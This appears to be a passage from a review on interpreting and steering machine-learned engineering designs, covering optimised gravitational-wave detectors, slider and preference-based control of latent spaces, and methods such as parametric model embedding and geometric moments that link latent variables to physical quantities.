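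The optimiser produced about 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a proposed successor to the present detectors, even after Krenn and colleagues had optimised Voyager's parameters for the same signals. (The paper usually gives the number as 50, but its figures for the separate targets add up to 59.) The maximum gain in sensitivity over the optimised Voyager was a factor of 2.2 to 5.3, depending on the kind of signal. These results come from simulations, and a design's score can mislead. When Krenn and colleagues evaluated designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, the optimiser produced detectors with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies.

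The researchers published detailed explanations of three designs. To simplify each design, they first set each mirror or beam splitter in turn to its highest or lowest transmission and kept the change if it made little difference to the sensitivity. They also removed unnecessary spaces, replaced groups of mirrors that merely shifted the phase of the light with single mirrors, and optimised what was left. They could then compare the remaining parts with known devices.

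Most of the designs Krenn and colleagues examined share an unusual way of lighting the arms. In the version for a broad range of frequencies, two 36-watt lasers feed the arms from their far ends, whereas Voyager has one 152-watt laser in front of a central beam splitter. The two lasers are in opposite phase, and a mirror covers one of the beam splitter's outputs. As a result, the laser light cancels at the other output, while the signals from the two arms add up. When the researchers replaced this arrangement with Voyager's in the simulation, the optical response stayed the same, which shows that the two layouts do the same job.

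The design for detecting supernovae contains mirrors of only 10 grams, which the pressure of the light can move. To test whether this movement mattered, Krenn and colleagues made all the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation. They found that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise, and recognised the effect as a more general form of the optical spring, which physicists had already studied in LIGO's layout.

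The third design, for signals from merged neutron stars, was the least intuitive. Krenn and colleagues explained a simplified version that was only half as sensitive, so their explanation does not cover what made the original more sensitive. They simplified the other designs automatically and put them in a public collection. The simplification shows which components can be removed without much loss, and some of these designs share features with the three that were explained, but the paper does not explain them individually.

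### The price of an explanation

| Design | Evidence that it works | Parts that matter | Why it works | Reported cost of explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues' latent aerofoils | simulation | can be tested on the outline | standard theory explains lift, but not small differences in noise | none given |
| Princeton amplifiers | hardware | little studied | little studied | none given |
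| New tile layouts | simulation | signal paths and isolated metal identified | approximate circuits | about $2 and 16 minutes per layout |
| Thompson's circuit | tests on a real chip | 32 cells | explained except for the timing mechanism | extensive laboratory work |
| Three detectors | simulation | identified | explained in simplified form | manual analysis, and half the sensitivity in one case |
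| Other detectors | simulation | partly identified | some shared features | none given |

These few cases can't show how often meaningful parameters help, partly because some became well known for being strange. But an engineer can use a short calculation to explain the lift of an aerofoil generated from latent variables, while no one has individually explained most of the detectors, even though all their parameters are physical quantities.

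Understanding a finished design seems to depend more on the available theory than on the design's parameters. Krenn and colleagues could recognise an optical spring because physicists already knew what one was. Thompson and Layzell found no known mechanism that fitted their observations.

Whether a design can be understood also depends on where it was optimised. A design optimised in a simulator can score well only through effects that the simulator includes, and an analyst can switch those effects off one at a time, as Krenn and colleagues did with the pressure of light. Thompson's circuit was optimised on silicon, where any physical property of the chip could raise the score, including ones that nobody had thought to model. However, an explanation that is correct for a simulated object may omit something that affects the real one.

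The search for detector designs had ignored thermal noise, which comes from random motion in the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for the simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities between lightweight mirrors. Because they knew what those cavities did, they could look for a fix that preserved that function. A longer cavity allows a wider beam, which averages out more of the noise, so they raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

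## How designers steer a design when the parameters mean nothing to them

Steering a design means bringing it to an intended state by deliberately changing the system's inputs. Designers can do this without predicting what a change will do. They only have to notice afterwards whether it helped, and undo it if it didn't. Someone in a shower with two unmarked taps can find a comfortable temperature this way without knowing beforehand which tap is hot. This is an objection to the third step of the pessimistic argument, that designers cannot steer a design they don't understand.

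Trial and error works only if the inputs can produce the intended state, the designer can tell a better result from a worse one, and each attempt is quick, because a designer who waits a day for every simulation can't make two hundred attempts.

Designers also have several handles on the result:

- They can change the parameters themselves, for example with one slider for each latent variable.
- They can choose among examples or blend them, and leave the software to work out the parameter values.
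- They can change the objective or the constraints and let an optimiser find new values.
- They can change the training data, and with it the range of designs that the decoder can produce.

A designer who works with examples, objectives or training data never has to set a latent variable by hand.

### A mixing desk for chairs

In *DeepCloud*, Bidgoli and Veloso (2019) described an early tool that let designers control latent variables. They trained an autoencoder on chairs, cars, hats and tables, compressing each object from a cloud of 2,048 points into 32 latent variables. In the first version, the user changed some of these variables by moving both hands above a sensor. Bidgoli and Veloso found it cumbersome to hold one gesture still while moving the fingers to change something else, so they replaced the sensor with a music mixing desk.

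Eight sliders on the desk controlled eight latent variables, and a short animation showed what each slider did. One added a spoiler to a car. Another made a chair larger and also opened a gap in its back. The user could also blend several existing objects, using the sliders to set the weight of each.

In ordinary parametric modelling, a skilled person defines every parameter and its connections to the others, and so knows what each one does. But a drastic change to the shape usually requires a new model. A learned model saves this work and covers more varied shapes, but its parameters are harder to understand. Bidgoli and Veloso's paper gives an early description of this as "a trade-off of transparency in favor of end-user convenience". The user has to discover useful effects by trial and error and remember them, and retraining the model changes what each parameter does.

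### Matching a target with unlabelled sliders

Experiments can measure how much this loss of transparency impairs steering. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked participants to reproduce a target image by moving unlabelled controls. Participants saw their own image, the target and the percentage agreement between the two. They worked until agreement reached 90%, but could skip to the next target after 30 seconds of active effort.

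Some participants worked with small black-and-white pictures, which varied in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Others worked with curves of the form

y(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

which is a straight line plus a wave. Its five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

For each kind of image, 15 people recruited online tried three sets of five controls in random order. One set changed the true factors directly, another changed the latent variables of a variational autoencoder, and the third changed those of a plain autoencoder. The disentanglement score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely each control corresponds to a single true factor.

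| Controls | Pictures: share of targets reached | Pictures: disentanglement | Curves: share of targets reached | Curves: disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The difference between the true factors and the plain autoencoder is large and statistically significant for both kinds of image. The variational autoencoder fell between them, but this is less certain because its differences from the two were only marginally significant.

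People reached some targets even with the plain autoencoder, whose controls they found baffling, so it is sometimes possible to steer a design without understanding its controls. But they failed far more often than they succeeded. The completion rates also depend on patience, since people who were allowed to skip after 30 seconds might have reached more targets if they had been made to keep trying.

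In separate sessions, Ross and colleagues asked students to think aloud. Students who had worked out what the controls did could often set them in a single pass, because they knew which way to move each one and roughly how far. When students couldn't interpret the controls, they moved one at a time and watched the agreement figure until it stopped rising. One student thought this was less tiring than trying to understand the controls, because it left enough attention to hold a conversation.

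A small calculation shows why this method is slow. Suppose that thickness is a + b and camber is a − b, in arbitrary units, where a and b are the settings of two sliders. The target has a thickness of 4 and a camber of 0, and the screen shows the mismatch

(a + b − 4)² + (a − b)²/4.

Both sliders start at 0. The designer adjusts a first and finds that its best setting is 3.2, then adjusts b and finds that its best setting is 1.28. The second pass gives 2.43 and 1.74, and the third gives 2.16 and 1.91. The settings are approaching the correct value of 2 for both, but the designer has to keep correcting each slider for the last change to the other. If one slider controlled thickness and the other controlled camber, a single pass would be enough.

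Another possible explanation for the results is that some models can produce fewer different images, so people find the target sooner by chance. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed. But it can't explain the result for the curves, where the true factors could reproduce every curve exactly and still gave the highest completion rate.

They also tried a more conventional quiz, which asked people to judge whether one hidden parameter of an image was low, medium or high, using example images with known values of that parameter. The quiz did not reliably separate the models. For the curves, when the examples were sorted into low, medium and high, people scored higher with the plain autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true factors (65%). People were matching pictures without thinking about the parameter, and the autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that matching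 was trivial. Some true factors were also impossible to judge by eye, because a wave whose phase is almost a full cycle, for example, looks the same as one whose phase is almost zero. A test of one parameter at a time, such as the one in the lattice-material experiment, may therefore be a poor guide to how well people can use all the parameters together.

### Handwritten digits and the people who dropped out

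The pictures and curves came from known formulas, unlike real design data, so Ross and colleagues repeated the task with handwritten digits and lowered the required agreement to 75%. With five controls, people reached about 38% of the targets using a plain autoencoder and 40% using a variational one, so the variational autoencoder's apparent advantage almost disappeared. A variant trained to make its latent variables statistically independent raised the figure to about 62%. The best result, about 73%, came from a model trained with labels, which had a separate control for choosing the digit.

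These figures leave out many of the people who struggled most. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to reproduce at least one of the seven digits, and recruited replacements until they had 15 people for each model. For the models with ten latent variables, they kept 88% of those who used the model with a digit control and 42% of those who used the plain autoencoder. The published completion rates for these groups, 0.71 and 0.35, probably understate the difference. If everyone they excluded had solved nothing, the rates among all recruits would have been about 0.62 and 0.15. However, some exclusions were not due to a difficult latent space, because several people never noticed the buttons for choosing a digit.

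Eight of the ten students in the think-aloud sessions also complained that the agreement figure did not match their own sense of whether two digits looked alike. Someone who steers by an inaccurate number is poorly guided, and so is an optimiser with a badly chosen objective.

### The cost of each extra slider

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) kept the model the same and varied the number of sliders. It asked 138 people to reproduce portraits generated by StyleGAN2, a neural network that produces realistic faces. Each participant worked with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, which followed the principal components of the latent space. The study did not show participants an agreement figure, because some participants in the earlier study had watched that number and ignored what the sliders did.

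Each additional slider increased the number of slider movements by an estimated 19% and the task time by about 22 seconds. If the 19% applied at every step, ten sliders would take almost five times as many movements as one. People also finished further from the target with more sliders. They always did the tasks in order from fewest sliders to most, so practice may have made the larger sets look easier than they were, while tiredness may have had the opposite effect.

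In half of their tasks, participants used sliders with five small preview images along their length, each showing the face that position would produce. Previews give designers some of the knowledge they lack when sliders are unlabelled. With plain sliders, people often moved away from the target at first, apparently to find out what each slider did, and then tried the sliders from top to bottom. With previews, they chose a relevant slider sooner and overshot less. They also needed fewer movements, and the number of movements hardly grew once there were more than about four sliders.

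But Dang and colleagues found no evidence that previews made people faster or more accurate. Looking at up to 50 small faces takes time, and the previews updated after a short delay. Of the 78 participants who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels. Dang and colleagues recommend showing no more than three to five sliders at once, though they expect people could manage more if the sliders were easier to interpret.

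### Steering by choosing

In both slider experiments, people could see the exact image they had to produce. A designer who wants an elegant wheel or a comfortable-looking chair usually has no such image, but may still know which of two designs is better. In preference-based search, the designer only has to compare options, and the software chooses the parameter values for the next ones.

Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, treat the designer's taste as an unknown function g, which assigns a goodness to every list of parameter values x. They don't ask for a mark out of ten, because people mark inconsistently when they haven't seen the other possibilities, and their standards drift. Instead, the software uses the choices so far to estimate g at every point, together with the uncertainty of each estimate. It then looks for the point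 with the greatest expected improvement,

EI(x) = average of max(g(x) − g(x⁺), 0)

where x⁺ is the best design so far and the average covers the plausible values of g. A design that is certain to be better by 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.1. One that is equally likely to be better or worse by 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.25, because the designer can simply ignore it if it turns out worse. The search therefore tries uncertain designs as well as safe ones.

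One round might go as follows for a model with four latent variables, each between 0 and 1:

1. The best design so far is at c = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the point with the greatest expected improvement is (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The step from one to the other is u = (0.2, 0, 0, −0.2).
2. The software chooses a second step v at right angles to u, so that the flat surface containing both has the highest average expected improvement. Suppose that this gives v = (0, 0.3, 0.1, 0).
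3. The screen shows 25 designs from this surface in a five-by-five grid. The best design so far is in the middle, and the corners are c + u, c − u, c + v and c − v.
4. The designer clicks on the design halfway from the middle to the corner c + u, which is at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4). A finer grid appears around it, and the designer clicks on the nearest design in the direction of v, at (0.6, 0.575, 0.525, 0.4). In two still finer grids, the designer keeps the middle design.
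5. The software records that this design is better than the original middle and the four corners, revises its estimate of g, and constructs a new grid.

The designer has changed all four latent variables without seeing any of them.

*Computational Design with Crowds* (2020) describes an earlier version that offered a single slider between two designs instead of a grid. The first slider joined two random designs. When Koyama and colleagues replaced the human with test functions, the grid reached good solutions in far fewer rounds than the slider. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) uses the same kind of grid.

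There is less evidence from people. Koyama and colleagues asked six people to improve the colours of two photographs, using 12 hidden parameters. Participants were satisfied after an average of 5.4 rounds of about 15 seconds each, excluding one task in which a participant liked the original photograph and wasn't sure when to declare success. But nobody did the same task with ordinary sliders for comparison, and the hidden parameters were familiar quantities such as brightness and contrast. The researchers also tried a harder case themselves, using the grid to design human bodies in a learned space of ten variables with no obvious meaning. After seven rounds, they had matched a character's description in a detective novel to their own satisfaction.

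The method assumes that the designer's taste stays the same, but one participant reported choosing "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". Koyama and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the grid encourages exploration, but it also means that the early choices may have misinformed the later rounds. The method also works poorly with more than about 20 parameters, and it requires designs that people can judge at a glance, which they can't do for a bracket's stiffness or a blade's noise. The drone study, in which pictures made people's choices worse, suggests that appearance can distract from performance.

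Examples can also set a direction. Fan, Vuaille and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Latent Autoencoder with Self-Attention for Structural Image Synthesis*, trained a model with 64 latent variables on blueprints of car parts at BMW. They took two blueprints in which a similar component appeared at different angles, encoded them as ω₁ and ω₂, and decoded the blends

(1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂, with α between 0 and 1.

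As α increased, the component gradually rotated. An engineer could use this to control the angle without finding out which of the 64 variables represent it. Fan and colleagues say that editing the variables directly would take "significant effort", because someone would first have to analyse what they represent. But this method can only blend existing designs, and everything else that differs between them changes along with the angle.

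### Steering by objectives and constraints

In engineering, designers can often specify the intended state directly as a level of performance. Lee, Hube and Elgeti (2023), in *Neural Networks vs. Splines*, optimised the small blocks that mix molten plastic as a rotating screw drives it through a machine. The latent variables had no intuitive meaning, but the objective did. It measured how far the flow spread out groups of particles that had started close together. The best block scored 0.077, compared with 0.042 for a block optimised with splines.

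Lee and colleagues expected an optimiser to raise the score simply by making the block bigger, which would have taught them nothing, so they scaled every block to the same volume. They didn't have to know which latent variables affected size, because they could measure the volume of each block the decoder produced and rescale the block.

This way of steering fails when designers can't express what they want as a formula. Danhaive and Mueller's *Design subspace learning* addresses the problem for buildings, which have to look right as well as stand up. Their example is a large steel roof with 36 adjustable heights. They compressed the heights into two latent variables, which form a map on the screen, and added a dial from 0 to 1 for structural performance. An architect can start at 0, with the lightest roofs, and turn the dial up to see heavier ones if none of those is attractive. The architect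 never has to define "attractive". However, the two latent variables have no fixed effect, because the same point on the map can give a different roof at each dial setting.

A search that returns several good designs, instead of only the best one, also lets engineers act on preferences they hadn't stated. One of the algorithms Lee and colleagues used found blocks of different shapes with nearly the same score, and they suggest an engineer could choose the one that is easiest to make or clean.

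Designers can also state the wrong problem, as some of the engine-bracket designers did. An omission may be harder to notice than a mistake, because an optimiser can worsen any quantity left out of both the objective and the constraints. The search for a quiet aerofoil set a maximum thickness but no minimum, so its constraints alone would allow a blade too thin to hold its internal beam. The search for gravitational-wave detectors similarly left out thermal noise.

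Moving latent variables by hand carries the same risk. A designer who wants more camber may thicken the section without noticing, as with the sliders in the rotation example. Familiar parameters reduce this risk but don't remove it. Raising the camber of a NACA section doesn't change its thickness, but it does change the twisting force on the blade, which a designer watching only the lift will miss.

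The remedy in each case is to measure more quantities on the decoded design and constrain those that matter. But a small latent space limits how many quantities the designer can fix exactly, because each one generally removes one degree of freedom. With four latent variables, fixing the lift, drag and thickness therefore leaves a single curve of possible designs, and fixing a fourth quantity leaves isolated points or no design at all. Limits such as "no more than 12% thick" leave more freedom than exact values because they rule out only part of the space.

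### Steering by the training data

No setting of the latent variables can produce a design outside the decoder's range. The slider experiments could not reveal this problem because the researchers generated every target with the same model the participants used, so every target could be reached. A designer with a new idea has no such guarantee. Bidgoli and Veloso warn that kinds of objects missing from the training data will not appear in the results. Pushing the variables to extreme values is an unreliable way around this. Dang and colleagues limited their sliders to between −5 and 5 partly because larger values could spoil the faces.

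An optimiser is also limited by the training set. Lee and colleagues had no library of mixing blocks, so they made 2,659 training shapes by bending and stretching a triangle, a square, a hexagon and a cylinder. The best blocks were triangular or widened towards the top. Lee and colleagues caution that these are only the best shapes the training set allows, and they expect a more varied set to yield better ones.

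A designer who chooses the examples influences every design that follows. Danhaive and Mueller did this deliberately. They first simulated 1,000 roofs spread evenly over the possibilities and fitted a fast approximation to the results. They then used it to choose more roofs to simulate, mostly light ones, and repeated the process until they had 6,771. The decoder learned mainly from roofs that use little steel, so an architect exploring the map is less likely to waste time on poor designs. The architect is also less likely to find a heavy roof with some other merit, and turning the dial up can't produce kinds of roof that were missing from the data. To limit this risk, they let some apparently poor roofs through the selection at random.

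Changing the data is the slowest way to steer, because someone has to collect or simulate new examples and retrain the model. Designers then have to relearn what the sliders do. Those who steer by example have less to relearn, because they can run the same two blueprints through the new encoder and blend them as before, provided the new model still reproduces both.

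## Methods that reconnect parameters to physical quantities

Designers who steer by examples or objectives don't need to set the latent variables directly, but many engineers would prefer variables they can interpret. A company may already have a computer model of its product with named dimensions, and its simulation software may accept only designs in that form. Researchers have tried five ways to connect learned variables to such quantities: recovering the original parameters from the learned ones, adding physical data to the shapes before the analysis, training the model with named inputs, labelling the latent space after training, and writing the design as a readable program. The tests of measurement, control and explanation show how far each method succeeds.

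### Recovering the original parameters

An ordinary principal component analysis of outlines gives no route back to the dimensions in the company's model. Serani and Diez (2022), in *Parametric Model Embedding*, solved this problem with a small change to the table of data. The method has five steps:

1. Draw many random settings of the original parameters u and generate the shape for each.
2. Make a table with one column per design. The upper rows hold the displacement of each surface point, and the lower rows hold the original parameters, all measured from their averages.
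3. Give the lower rows zero weight, so that they have no influence on which patterns the analysis finds.
4. Solve the principal component problem. Each pattern now has two parts: z, a displacement of the surface, and v, the accompanying change in the original parameters.
5. Keep N patterns and recover the parameters of any design from

u ≈ ⟨u⟩ + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_N v_N

where ⟨u⟩ is the average setting and the x's are the new, reduced variables.

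Rows with zero weight still produce an answer because the equations compute how each original parameter varies with each pattern. Every entry of v is the covariance of an original parameter with x, divided by the variance of x. This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the parameter from x. If the surface depends linearly on the parameters, as it does for a spline's control points, the recovered parameters reproduce the pattern exactly. For parameters such as angles of rotation, the formula is only an approximation.

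Suppose that a curve has two neighbouring control points at average heights of 40 and 60 millimetres, and each can move up to 10 millimetres either way, independently of the other. An engineer records the height of the surface at two places. The surface at the first place moves by 0.6 times the movement of the first control point plus 0.4 times that of the second, and at the second place these shares are reversed. The leading pattern raises both places together and accounts for 96% of the variation. Keeping only that pattern gives

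(first height, second height) ≈ (40, 60) + x₁ × (0.71, 0.71)

If the optimiser sets x₁ to 10, the control points' heights are 47.1 and 67.1 millimetres, and the engineer can type them into the existing model. But x₁ always raises or lowers both control points together.

The parameters this method recovers have exactly as much physical meaning as the originals. Thickness and camber would pass all three tests, while control points do less well. The reduced variables gain very little, because they are still principal components and do no better on the tests than other principal components.

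Serani and Diez tested the method on the NACA 0012 aerofoil, drawn with 14 movable control points, and on a destroyer hull with 22 parameters. Four reduced variables captured 95% of the geometric variation for the aerofoil, and seven did so for the hull. Each of the seven may change all 22 original parameters at once. With the reduced variables, the optimiser took 100 simulations to cut the aerofoil's drag by about 35%, compared with about 450 with the original parameters. The average saving across both problems was about 60%, although the comparison appears to rest on a single search for each problem and set of variables.

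### Adding physical data

Parametric model embedding still ranks patterns by how much they change the shape, which may have little to do with performance. *Extending Parametric Model Embedding with Physical Information for Design-space Dimensionality Reduction* (Serani, Palma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds simulation results to the table. The physics-informed version adds rows for the pressure over the surface and for totals such as lift and drag. It divides each kind of data by its variance so that no quantity dominates just because its numbers are large. The physics-driven version also deletes the rows that describe the shape. Both versions keep the original parameters at zero weight, so the recovery formula still works.

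The table shows how many reduced variables each version needed to capture 95% of the variation in its own data.

| Object | Original parameters | Shape only | Shape and physics | Physics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil | 20 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Underwater glider | 32 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Ship propeller | 38 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Destroyer hull | 27 | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The last three columns are not a ranking, because "95%" refers to different data in each. Five variables that capture nearly all the differences in the glider's lift, drag and pressure may omit much of the variety in its shape. The paper also doesn't compare optimised designs, so it doesn't show whether the physical versions lead to better ones.

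The propeller shows the benefit most clearly. When the analysis used shapes alone, the leading patterns mainly changed the blades' chord and their rake, which is how far the blade sections shift along the shaft. These changes move a lot of surface, but rake has almost no influence on performance. The analysis dropped the sections' camber, which moves little surface but strongly affects the pressure. Once the table included physical data, the first pattern was mostly about efficiency, and the original parameter with the largest share in it was the blade's pitch near its tip, which traditional design methods also treat as important. An engineer can therefore see which familiar parameters matter, so the reduced variables do better than ordinary principal components on the explanation test. They do no better on the measurement test, because each is still a mixture that only the stored patterns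 define.

The recovery formula is linear, so it can also miss a strong influence. Suppose a section's camber can be positive or negative and drag rises equally in both directions. The average slope between camber and drag is then zero, so a pattern made up of drag alone would recover no change in camber, even if drag depended only on camber.

Obtaining the physical data also requires many simulations. Serani and colleagues generated 16,385 designs for each object and simulated them with fast, approximate programs wherever possible. After they removed failed simulations and extreme results, between 5,330 and 13,615 designs remained. The patterns also depend on the simulated conditions. They simulated the glider at a speed of 0.25 metres a second and an angle of 8° to the water, and different parameters might matter at another speed or angle.

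### Geometric moments as a cheaper substitute

Khan, Kaklis and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-supervised Dimension Reduction*, avoided most of this cost by replacing simulation results with geometric moments. A moment is a sum over the whole volume of a body,

M = ∫ xᵖ y^q zʳ dV

where p, q and r are whole numbers that add up to the order of the moment. The moment of order zero is the volume. Those of order one, divided by the volume, locate the centre, and those of order two describe how widely the material is spread around it. To remove the effects of position and size, Khan and colleagues measure x, y and z from the centre and divide the result by the volume raised to the power 1 + (p + q + r)/3.

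A brick measuring 4 by 2 by 1 has a volume of 8 and a second-order moment along its longest side of 8 × 4²/12 = 10.67. Dividing the moment by the volume to the power 5/3, which is 32, gives 0.333. Doubling every side raises the moment to 341.3 and the divisor to 1,024, so the result is still 0.333.

A moment passes the measurement test because an engineer can compute it from a scan of the object without a learned model. It sometimes passes the explanation test too. In a classical formula for slender ships, wave resistance depends on how quickly the hull's cross-section changes along its length, and moments along the hull describe how the cross-section is distributed. Other kinds of resistance depend on local smoothness and curvature, and Khan and colleagues warn that moments may have little connection with these.

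However, the optimiser changes patterns that combine moments with surface displacements, rather than changing the moments directly. According to the paper, "no physical interpretation is generally expected" of such variables. The moments influence which patterns the analysis selects, but designers can't use them as controls.

The paper's main example was a destroyer hull with 27 original parameters. The resistance figures below are averages over three searches, in units of 0.0001. The original hull had a resistance of 10.25.

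| Data used to find the patterns | Variables needed for 95% | Wave-resistance coefficient after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 15 | 6.68 |
| Shape and simulated wave resistance | 8 | 6.54 |
| Shape and moments of one order | 8 | 6.69 to 6.85 |
| Shape and moments of two orders | 6 | 6.97 to 7.09 |
| Shape and moments of three orders | 5 | 6.99 |
| Shape and third-order moments of four parts of the hull | 9 | 6.11 |

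Moments of one order reduced the number of variables as much as simulated resistance did, and they took much less time to compute. Computing all the moments of a hull with 2.5 million mesh points took about nine seconds, while one simulation of a hull with a much coarser mesh took 69 seconds. The searches with moments also improved faster at the start. But all the versions with moments of the whole hull finished slightly behind the version with shape alone, and the paper found no significant difference between the final designs.

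Adding moments also helped less than the fall from 15 variables to five suggests. With equal numbers of variables, the versions with moments reproduced the hulls about as accurately as the version with shape alone. A few patterns account for most of the variation in the moments, so adding moments makes it easier to reach 95% of the total variation without describing the hull any better. For a wing with 33 parameters, the reduction was smaller, from 14 variables to 11.

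*Physics-Informed Geometric Operators to Support Surrogate, Dimension Reduction and Generative Models* (Khan, Masood and colleagues, 2024) later added measures of curvature and Fourier descriptors, which represent a shape as a sum of waves. It reports that generative models trained with this extra information produce more valid and more varied designs. These quantities are also measurable, but they still serve as training data and not as labels for the latent variables.

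### Named inputs and separation penalties

A more direct solution is to give the model a named input from the start. During training, the decoder receives the measured thickness of each aerofoil along with its latent variables. Afterwards a designer sets the thickness and lets the latent variables describe the rest of the shape. The students' lattice software worked this way, with inputs for lines, diagonals and triangles. The input can also be a measure of performance instead of geometry. Khan and colleagues mention an aerofoil model by Yonekura and Suzuki that takes the lift coefficient as an input.

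A named input passes the measurement test if its name refers to something an engineer can measure. Whether it passes the control test depends on how well the decoder has learned to follow it. A designer who requests 12% thickness may receive a section that is 10.8% thick, especially if the other settings are unusual. The designer can correct this exactly by multiplying each surface's distance from the midline by 12/10.8, or 1.11. No such correction exists for lift, which engineers have to simulate for every training example and then check on every new design. Even when thickness and lift are named inputs, the remaining latent variables have no names.

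Another approach is to penalise latent variables that overlap, as the bell-curve term of the variational autoencoder already does. Swannet, Varriale and Doan explain in *Latent Space Correlation for Interpretable Airfoil Parameterization Using Variational Autoencoders* that when an engineer increases the penalty's weight, the model stores less redundant information and some variables stop affecting the outline. In their model of 1,619 aerofoils, two of the eight latent variables became inactive. With too much weight, the model's outlines lose their variety, as they did for Kou and colleagues.

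The penalty doesn't refer to thickness, camber or any other physical quantity. Separating the variables therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them will pass the tests, as the identifiability results imply.

### Labels added after training

Swannet and colleagues preferred to let the model learn its own variables and to label them afterwards. They moved each latent variable two standard deviations either way from its average, kept the others at their averages, and measured 19 properties of the decoded aerofoils. They then calculated the correlation between each property and each latent variable. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the two have an exact linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

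| Latent variable | Strongest correlation with a geometric property |
|---|---|
| z₀ | 0.36, angle between the surfaces at the rear edge |
| z₁ | 0.69, position of the maximum camber |
| z₂ | 0.49, angle of the midline at the front edge |
| z₃ | 0.94, maximum thickness |
| z₄ | 0.94, maximum camber |
| z₅, z₆ | none (inactive) |
| z₇ | −0.86, position of the highest point of the upper surface |

Two of the six active variables closely match thickness and camber, which is surprising because latent axes are arbitrary. They also have the expected aerodynamic effects. The thickness variable correlates at 0.96 with how fast lift increases with angle of attack, and the camber variable correlates at −0.86 with the angle of zero lift. But z₀ and z₂ have no obvious physical label, and anyone who retrained the model would have to check the labels again.

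Moving one variable at a time can hide a failure of the control test. In the invented relation used earlier to illustrate a misleading label,

thickness = 12 + 2x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂

the last term vanishes whenever either variable is at 0. Sweeping each variable in turn through 0 would therefore give a perfect correlation of 1 between x₁ and thickness. Random settings of both variables between −2 and 2 would give about 0.76. Yet in the sixth of the space where x₂ is below −1.33, raising x₁ makes the section thinner. Even the correlation from random settings is only an average, and it doesn't reveal where the label fails.

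Swannet and colleagues also tried random settings, and report that the correlations approached those from the sweeps as the number of samples grew. This makes large reversals less likely for thickness and camber. Ruling them out would require checking whether thickness rises with z₃ in each part of the latent space.

Symbolic regression can give more detail than a correlation. It searches through combinations of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, for a short formula that fits the data. Given enough decoded outlines, it might recover the relation above, including the product x₁x₂. A designer could then predict the reversal and solve for a desired thickness. For a thickness of 15%, x₁ has to be 0.86 when x₂ is 1. When x₂ is −1, x₁ would have to be 6, far outside the range from −2 to 2, so the designer has to change x₂ first.

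A formula in the opposite direction, giving x₁ in terms of thickness, camber and other measurable quantities, would be even more useful. An engineer could use it to calculate x₁ from a finished blade without the decoder, so x₁ would pass the measurement test. The formula would have to be accurate on designs not used to fit it, because a sufficiently flexible search can find an expression that fits almost any small dataset.

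Researchers can also label directions that lie between the axes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of latent variables, fitted to predict one quantity, and its weights define a direction in the latent space. Tognaccini and colleagues used linear probes in their study of airflow, and the probes predicted the angle to the wind much better than they predicted thickness.

Adjusting a design along a probe's direction may also change other quantities, even if the probe predicts its own quantity well. Suppose thickness is 12 + 2x₁ and camber is 2 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, both in per cent of the chord. The probe for thickness points along x₁, but raising x₁ by one unit also adds half a percentage point of camber. To thicken the section at constant camber, the designer has to lower x₂ by one unit for each unit added to x₁. The designer therefore needs a probe for every quantity that should stay fixed, and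 has to measure the decoded designs to confirm that the fitted relations still hold away from the examples.

### Designs written as programs

All these methods keep the design as a list of numbers. An alternative is to encode it as a short program that a person can read. Consider a wing with 11 ribs, numbered from 0 at the root to 10 at the tip. A list would need 22 numbers for their thicknesses and chords. A program could state two rules for rib i:

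thickness = 15 − 0.6i per cent

chord = 2 − 0.1i metres

Changing 0.6 to 0.4 makes the tip rib 11% thick instead of 9%, and the reader can see that every other rib except the one at the root becomes thicker too. The constants pass the measurement test, because an engineer can measure the ribs and calculate how quickly they taper. They also pass the control test, and aerodynamic theory explains why the taper matters.

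Sören Arlt, Mario Krenn and colleagues used this kind of encoding for experiments in quantum optics. A conventional search finds one arrangement of optical equipment for producing one particular quantum state of several photons. Producing a larger state of the same kind requires a new search, and a physicist has to guess what the solutions have in common. Arlt and colleagues instead trained a language model to write Python programs that take a size as input and construct an arrangement for the state of that size. For some families of states, the programs contained general constructions that physicists had not known.

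A program of this kind is easier to test than a label on a latent variable, because a researcher can run it for sizes that nobody used in finding it. If the program expresses a real rule, it should work for those sizes too.

But a readable program may not explain the design. One that simply listed the 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit wouldn't explain how the circuit works. A variable called "thickness" in the code may control something else, so an engineer still has to change it and measure the result. Short programs also tend to produce regular designs. The irregular tile patterns on the Princeton chips might need programs nearly as long as the patterns themselves, and a search restricted to short programs would then miss them.

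### Invalid shapes and lost variety

A clearly labelled variable is of little use if many of its settings produce impossible objects. Reducing the number of variables can cause this problem even when every original parameter has sensible limits. In the example with two control points, suppose the engineer keeps both patterns and lets each reduced variable cover the full range found in the samples. When both variables are at their highest setting, the first control point rises by 20 millimetres, twice its limit. Half of all combinations break the limits, because the permitted settings form a diamond that fills only half of the square of possible settings.

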